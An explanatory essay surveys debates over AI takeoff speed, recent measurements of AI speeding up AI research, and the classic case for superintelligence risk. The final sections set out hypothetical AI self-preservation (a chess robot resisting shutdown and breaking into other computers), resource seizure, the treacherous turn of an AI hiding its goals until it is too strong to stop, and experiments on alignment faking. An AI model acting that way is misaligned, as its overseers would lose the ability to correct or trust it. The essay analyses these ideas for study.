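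That concession made the question of who would lead harder for Yudkowsky. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. On this view, a single project needs secrecy as well as speed to win, and a slower takeoff requires more secrecy.

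The dispute rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, which depends on deep insights that a small team could have. Hanson gave more weight to content, the vast stock of knowledge and methods that minds and economies accumulate bit by bit. He thought AI developers would buy and sell improved parts of minds, as companies trade other products, so a project that cut itself off from this trade would fall behind.

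Yet Hanson also expected fast growth. He thought that copies of human brains running on computers would arrive first and make the economy double very quickly. A two-year foom is not especially fast compared with the doubling times he forecast. The two men disagreed much more about whether one project could do it alone.

They also disagreed about what could count as evidence. Hanson wanted any new theory to be shown to work on nearby, familiar cases before anyone applied it to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked which familiar cases would have let an observer predict the arrival of human intelligence, and Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do so. Hanson used farming and industry as precedents because their benefits had spread widely, while Yudkowsky cited the origin of life and the human mind, where the winners had left everything else behind. Neither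 named an event in the next few years that would change his mind.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, gave a more measurable definition in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

World output grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. If successive doublings took four years, two years and one year, output would rise eightfold in seven years, which Christiano would call slow and Bostrom would call moderate. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one and make a great deal of money from it, so the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones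 have already transformed.

The speed of progress would also affect who leads. Christiano argued that if an AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money on a weaker system a little earlier, gained a large military advantage and used it to take the owner's resources. Gradual progress would therefore leave few opportunities for a surprise conquest.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched history for periods of growth that were fast by Christiano's ratio, meaning that world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this test. This gives Christiano some support, though estimates of economic output in the Stone Age are very rough.

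*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that the test can fail to detect gradual progress. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 106, 121, 172 and 367 at the end of the next four years. Output more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

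Gradual progress can also be very quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The article compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

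### Past jumps and a world of services

Christiano's argument assumes that big jumps in technology are rare. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tested this on 37 technological trends and in 2020 reported ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. These included the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per kilogram, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, measured by how fast a message could cross the ocean.

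Jumps are therefore possible, but ten in 37 overstates how common they are, because the team looked for technologies that might contain one. A jump on one measure may also change little at first. The 1858 cable failed after about three weeks, and a lasting one did not open until 1866. The bomb supports Yudkowsky's view better because it changed world politics at once.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, questioned whether a single system would make the leap to superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictured a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task such as translating a text or testing a program. Some would develop new services, so AI would improve AI through ordinary research and development, without any one system that rewrote itself or pursued its own goals. Drexler could accept that the whole collection might quickly become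 superintelligent while denying that a lone agent would run it.

One reply to Drexler is that customers will want agents, because an AI that handles a long job from start to finish saves them the work of connecting many services. Companies have since built such agents, along with general models that translate, write programs and test them, instead of a separate system for each task. Drexler's picture fits how AI is sold better than how it is built. Companies do rent AI out as a service, and many agents hand parts of a job to other programs.

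### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff Speeds* almost line by line and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) shows that they often struggled to understand each other but also had two real disagreements.

Yudkowsky did not expect the economy ever to double in four years. He thought it would keep growing at around 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. Regulation was a large part of his reasoning. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it. He thought a moderately clever AI would run into the same obstacles, and an AI clever enough to get around them could also end the world.

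Yudkowsky also argued that impact can depend on crossing a threshold, so a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year before it. Self-improvement might have a threshold too, as a nuclear chain reaction does.

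Christiano replied that if some system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and so would have gone first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. AI might then take roughly a year to become twice as useful, with later doublings taking perhaps six months and then three. He thought sudden jumps in progress happened mainly where few people had invested. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano attributed DeepMind's sudden success at Go to how little anyone had previously spent on the game. He expected that by the time AI was dangerous, the industry would have invested trillions of dollars and used up the easy gains.

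The comparison with a reactor helps Christiano more than Yudkowsky allowed. If the strength of the feedback loop rises smoothly through the threshold, the first explosion is weak, like the slow growth in Fermi's reactor. The explosion starts violently only if the loop goes from too weak to very strong in one step. Yudkowsky suggested possible causes of such a step, such as a new insight or a sudden hundredfold increase in computing. He also argued that money tends to go to the popular approach while the decisive invention comes from elsewhere, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. Both men's arguments depend on whether such a surprise occurs.

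Yudkowsky and Christiano then looked for something to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept counting past surprises as victories without having said in advance what he expected. Yudkowsky's boldest predictions were about the last days before a catastrophe, so nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on them.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did put probabilities on an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the world's best school students solve six problems over two days. Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he gave an 8% chance of this happening at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International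 Math Olympiad*, he specified that the AI had to exist before the contest.

Yudkowsky and Christiano scored the forecast in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given the event twice Christiano's probability. If none did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano said a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. But he warned that it would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

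In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researcher Alexander Wei, who explained that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A Google DeepMind model also reached gold. Both models solved five of the six problems and failed on the last and hardest, so the outcome to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. He confirmed that he had lost on his other forecast.

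Yudkowsky deserves his bit of credit, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. The result shows that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because a DeepMind system had already reached the silver-medal standard in 2024.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that borrows from both sides. It begins as Christiano might have expected, with unreliable AI assistants that improve steadily and earn growing sums. By early 2026 they make progress in algorithms 50% faster at the leading company, a fictional American firm called OpenBrain. Then the pace changes:

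| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than the best human programmers | March 2027 | 5 times |
| AI better than the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | 25 times |
| AI vastly better than the best AI researchers | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

At the last of these speeds, a year of ordinary progress takes less than five hours. Going from superhuman programming to superintelligence takes nine months. That leaves no time for world output to double over a four-year period beforehand, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though each step follows from the one before.

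The scenario also shows how speed can magnify a small lead. A Chinese project steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays about two months behind. At 25 times the normal speed, two months equal more than four years of ordinary progress. Leaks of the kind Hanson describes do occur, but they do not keep the competitors level.

The year in the title of AI 2027 was never a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median estimate when it was published was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected later dates. In December 2025 the group released a new model that pushed back the full automation of programming by about three years, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In spring 2026 they moved their estimates part of the way back toward the earlier dates. The new model still allows for a very rapid final phase, but nobody has observed such a phase, and changing its start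 date does not test how fast it would be.

### What has held up

Hanson's main doubt has held up well. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the scenario he rejected, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big software innovation and races ahead. The leading AI projects now employ thousands of people and need huge numbers of chips made by other companies. Several of these projects, in two countries, are within months of one another. Yudkowsky had also expected that a well-designed mind could learn from fairly little data, with a small group of programmers as its first teachers, but the systems that succeeded needed vast amounts of text.

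Hanson was wrong to expect that the copying of brains would come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster, which makes his position less relevant than it was in 2008. Yudkowsky was also closer to the truth about generality, since one model can now do thousands of different tasks. In his 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson still thought that a local explosion required a long list of unlikely assumptions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says it is better to wait until most problems appear in a substantial form before working on them, though he allows for exceptions.

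Christiano's forecasts from 2021 have a mixed record. He correctly predicted that coding assistants would start out as poor products, improve gradually and greatly speed up programming before any intelligence explosion. He also expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, to start below $10 million a year and roughly double annually. The market grew many times faster. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Christiano also predicted that competitors would force the chip designer Nvidia to give up its large markup. That has not happened so far, which is slight evidence against his view that heavy investment wears down a leader's advantage.

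Christiano predicted investment better than Yudkowsky, who said that an AI industry with trillions of dollars in spending and revenue was close to "prohibited" on his model. Revenue is still far short of that, but the largest American technology companies planned to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres for AI. World output has kept growing at close to its usual rate. Yudkowsky expected this to continue until the end, but it is also consistent with Christiano's view if the four-year doubling of output he predicted has not yet begun.

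Yudkowsky's argument now relies less on speed. In 2021 he had already responded to several of Christiano's slower scenarios by saying that everyone would still die. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

After the Olympiad forecast, Christiano came to expect powerful AI sooner. In early 2022 he had given a 25% chance that AI would transform the world by 2040. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy. The 2030 date is hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff as he defined it, because world output would have to grow by about 19% a year from the start of 2027 to double over the four years to the end of 2030.

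## What has been measured about AI building AI

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and outside researchers have tested how well it does that work. Neither the figures nor the tests directly measure the strength of the feedback loop, which depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Several people have tried to estimate that strength, and their answers range from a loop far too weak to sustain itself to one that may soon be strong enough.

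### What the companies report

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. By May 2026, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before its coding agent launched in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

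Claude also became much better at experiments with a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so real training runs would probably speed up by less.

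Favaro and Clark also tested judgement. They found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% when it came from Mythos Preview. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that let Claude make every decision might therefore have corrected some mistakes but replaced many good choices with worse ones.

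Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of the company's AI research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

### More output and faster progress

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. An engineer who spends half the week writing code can finish at most twice as much work if AI makes the writing instantaneous, however many lines of code it produces. Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers began to produce code faster than people could review it. Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

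People also use AI for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes did not save it four years. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried to allow for this in a survey of technical workers by asking separately about speed and value. Respondents estimated their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

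Controlled experiments have the opposite bias, toward underestimating how much AI helps. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced programmers slower. When METR repeated the experiment, it struggled to get a fair sample because programmers now expected AI to help a great deal. METR (2026) concluded that the new study was missing the tasks where AI helps most, and probably some of the keenest AI users, so its estimate was likely too low.

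The share of work that AI does is also hard to interpret because, if AI takes over the easiest quarter of a research programme, the other three-quarters may still determine how long the programme takes. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is in spending rather than results, and it could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% of research computing or from 0.5% to 50%. If good ideas are becoming harder to find, a laboratory may need faster researchers just to keep improving its models at the same rate.

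### Tests of research ability

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, separately from how well they program. It used eight AI research problems on subjects such as choosing training data and predicting human preferences. The model described an experiment in words, a coding agent wrote and ran it, and the model read the results and planned the next one. The coding agent was the same for everyone, and each attempt could use one high-end AI chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

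The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

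The same attempts show no acceleration when one compares the final results and ignores how long they took. On that measure, the models' performance doubled about every 15 months throughout. They became much quicker at matching what an expert could achieve, but their best result within 40 hours kept improving at the same pace. This illustrates Ord's point that acceleration depends on the scale. The choice of scale greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into a model from the group behind *AI 2027*, in what they called a naive extrapolation, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

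None of the 540 solutions that models submitted contained a component that was new to the literature, and a search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best attempts found none either. The human experts did not invent anything on these problems either, so this is not clear evidence of a limit specific to AI. The experts combined published methods in 72% of their solutions, tuned an existing method in 20%, and changed part of one in 8%. They were more careful with evidence, though. The strongest of them measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

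By contrast, AI agents struggled with open-ended AI research in a July 2026 study by researchers at Princeton and other institutions. The two results can both be right, because TasteVal removes much of what makes research open-ended by supplying the problem, a reliable score and an answer within minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems to see how much knowing it helped, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Still, one would expect a drop of this size if much of the models' advantage came from having a clear target.

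Anthropic built a test called TASTE to measure how well models choose research problems, which TasteVal does not test. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and for each pair the model must pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preferred answers 77% of the time. The best model it tested agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. An agent that beats experts at a well-defined investigation could therefore still spend months on a question that was not worth investigating.

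### Competing uses of "recursive self-improvement"

People who accept all these results can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, because they define the term differently. The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham compare these definitions in a note for METR. Elon Musk and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use the term for any feedback in which AI helps improve AI, which has existed for years. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark mean an AI that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and they write that this has not happened yet.

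*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test in which each system in a series must help build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the next gain of a given size takes less effort or the same resources yield a bigger gain. The test does not depend on how much people still contribute.

Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call such continued acceleration "self-sustaining acceleration".

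### The economists' estimate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and Whitfill wrote with seven others, breaks this condition into three quantities:

- The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the growth equations, with research effort taken to include people, experiments and the work of AI systems.
- The response of research to capability is the rise in research effort that a more capable AI brings.
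- The response of capability to efficiency is the rise in AI capability that better algorithms bring.

Acceleration sustains itself if the three multiply to more than 1.

The economists set the return to research at 1, because algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year while staff and chips had also roughly tripled. At that return, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles to keep progress steady. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points, so the loop can sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

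To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that engineers got no clear benefit from AI at the time of the first model and a fourfold benefit by the second, as Anthropic's staff had reported. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a compound increase of 9% per point, about three-fifths of what the loop would need.

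The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes what people produce rather than research effort as a whole. If thinking and experiments matter equally, a fourfold gain in thinking only doubles research effort, and 9% a point becomes about 4%. The threshold could also be too high. In one estimate the economists cite, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. With staff and chips still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. The economists also think research has been responding more strongly to capability, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

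### Naam's argument and the replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the economists' model, and in that model's terms he puts the product of the three quantities at 0.1 to 0.2, below the 1 required.

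If the return to research and the response of capability to efficiency keep the values the economists chose, each point on the index would then add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would have raised it by 28% to 64%. That is far below the fourfold gain in the staff poll, but a rise in that range doesn't require extreme assumptions. If Anthropic's staff became twice as productive, rather than four times as productive, and thinking counts for half of research, their research effort would have risen by 41%.

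Naam adds that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each step forward has taken exponentially more resources, and that there was no sign of acceleration in the data. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Evidence against his point about acceleration came less than six weeks after his essay, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively credited AI with about 80%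 of the current acceleration.

The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out.

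A doubled pace does not by itself mean that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose each gain in capability leads, through better research, to a further gain half as large. That gain leads to another a quarter as large, and so on, and the total comes to twice the original gain. In general, if the loop has strength g and g is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the original. The economists' equations give the same result for steady growth. As long as staff and computing power keep growing at constant rates, a loop of strength 0.5 will eventually double the pace of progress and then hold it there. This makes it possible to compare the estimates:

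| Estimate | Strength of the loop (1 is self-sustaining) | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, ten times too weak | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| Naam, five times too weak | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| METR, if the pace rose 1.3 times | 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| METR, if the pace doubled | 0.5 | 2 times |
| The economists' 9% a point | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| METR, if the pace tripled | 0.67 | 3 times |

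METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, so its low end is close to Naam's range. Under its central estimate, the loop needs to become twice as strong, a much smaller gap than Naam calculated. The conversion assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and that the pace has settled. If researchers suddenly become more productive, as when a company adopts coding agents, progress speeds up more at first than in the long run, so the loop could be weaker than the table indicates. It could also still be getting stronger.

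Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She points out that capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if AI doubled the pace of overall progress by improving only the algorithms, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have sped up the thinking by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that AI now speeds up the thinking about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about twelvefold.

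Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold speed-up of researchers does not show that it will compound. By her reasoning, it takes roughly that much to double the pace of progress, and a loop of strength 0.5 could keep the pace doubled indefinitely without accelerating further.

Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, citing METR's findings. He now expects it by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in fields where answers are easy to check (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He still accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). The results on TasteVal and those on open-ended research also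 point to different answers on whether AI research is more like mathematics or more like an ordinary job.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert thinks AI will become central to AI research without causing runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that runaway progress would happen only if models kept improving themselves, each improvement made the next one larger, and the process lost no efficiency as it grew. He expects efficiency losses to build up and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

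Lambert thinks one source of loss is that the work AI can automate is narrow. An agent can keep lowering a single error score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score is not always more useful. When he was a doctoral student, there was similar excitement about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

He also doubts that a company can make good use of ever more agents. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four of them. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI managers would reach the same limit later, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. People would also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

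TasteVal supports Lambert's first point, since models did worse when they had no score to aim at. It can't test the second, because every attempt ran one experiment at a time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how well it addresses his argument. Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress could also be consistent with METR's main result. Steady progress appears as a straight line on the capabilities index, so if the line became twice as steep in late 2025 and stays that way, progress is linear again at twice the earlier rate.

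### How to tell acceleration from steady progress

If staff and computing power grow at constant rates, a loop of strength below 1 raises the pace of progress to a new, steady level, while a loop of strength above 1 keeps raising it. METR's comparison covers about a year of faster progress, which is too short to show which is happening. If progress on the index sped up to three and then four times the old rate, that would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop, provided the company had not also sped up its hiring or chip purchases.

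To rule that out, outsiders would need figures that companies mostly keep private. The economists ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is split between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They also suggest a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, a shortage of experiments is already holding the work back, and smarter AI will help less than the simple models assume.

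A company could also measure the loop directly by giving different models to randomly chosen research teams. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on the capabilities index, so by the economists' threshold, the loop would sustain itself if teams with the newer model were at least 15% more productive at research. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the effect was growing.

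Observers should check whether any acceleration extends to work that has no clear measure of success. The economists describe a narrow acceleration in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at learning in new surroundings or choosing worthwhile problems. METR's estimate covers only well-defined tasks, so it cannot distinguish this from a general rise in ability.

Models are also approaching the limits of what existing tests can measure. METR's best-known measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that this length was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research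 were becoming harder to measure as they grew.

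## Why a superintelligence was thought dangerous, and what depends on speed

Faster AI research is alarming mainly if the systems it produces are dangerous. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous rests on three claims: the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, its goals could be almost anything, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and remove threats, including people. Only the first claim is directly about speed, so much of the argument could still hold if takeoff were slow.

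### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

The second claim is called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on which final goal it can have. By "intelligence" he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

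The famous illustration is a hypothetical superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. It appears twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom first uses it to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. A superintelligence might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or it might want nothing but paperclips. He later uses it to illustrate a mistake in which well-meaning programmers design the goal badly, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

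Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the paperclip example to illustrate a different failure, in which developers choose a sensible goal but fail to instil it, and the AI ends up valuing some tiny molecular shape that nobody asked for. The Alignment Forum's entry is therefore now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. Choosing the goal more carefully would prevent the failure Bostrom described but not the one Yudkowsky described. In both versions, the AI may understand perfectly well what people want without wanting the same thing.

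The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend this modest claim and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair, because developers do not pick goals at random. Bostrom did give one reason for pessimism in 2012, which was that a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. That was more plausible when people expected to write an AI's goals by hand. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so it is no longer obvious that pi would be the easier goal. But a model can know what people value without sharing those values, and training still reinforces whatever scores well.

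### Why most goals favour survival and resources

The third claim goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in a March 2008 talk (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous if it were intelligent enough. It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could play no more chess. It would also break into other computers to play better. It would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Forbidding it to change its own program would not help much, because it could build a second machine to run the forbidden calculations.

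Bostrom turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal is, it will usually achieve more of it if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes smarter, improves its technology and acquires resources. He avoided Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have instrumental reasons to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as people do when they fill in their tax returns.

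An AI with a modest goal might still use ever more resources. If its goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then keep using resources to check the count. Bostrom noted that this would happen only if the extra checks used up nothing the AI valued and it had nothing better to do. His other extreme conclusions were also conditional. He argued that an AI would seek unlimited resources if it had no serious rivals and had technology that let it expand easily. He said that competition between several superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understood. The scenario in which a machine consumes everything therefore assumes that one system has already got far ahead.

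Critics have also doubted that a program's goal applies beyond the task its makers defined. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that an algorithm's goals have no meaning outside the set of options it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which choose among moves and have no representation of the off switch. But Omohundro was talking about systems that choose among actions in the world. An AI agent that writes programs and uses the internet can choose to copy files or change settings on the computer it runs on.

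### The treacherous turn

An AI with goals its makers would reject has a reason to hide them. While it is weak, it cooperates, because people would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. It no longer needs to cooperate once it is too strong to stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in his 2014 book. He imagined developers who see for years that smarter systems cause fewer accidents, test a new one in a closed environment, find that it behaves perfectly, and release it. The pattern they relied on fails when the AI becomes smart enough to gain more by disobeying.

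If the argument is right, good behaviour is poor evidence of good goals, because a safe AI and a patient dangerous one would pass the same tests. The argument can still be tested if AI improves gradually, since some systems should then be clever enough to attempt deception but not to do it well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite early experiments in which language models appear to have faked good behaviour because of longer-term goals. Such experiments show that a model can reason in this way, but not that it could keep up the pretence for years or would have a plan for taking over.

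### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But they object that each claim is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". The claim about control assumes general intelligence, which lets a machine do everything a human mind can do, only better. The claim about goals assumes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People can think about their goals and give up bad ones, and a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do the same.

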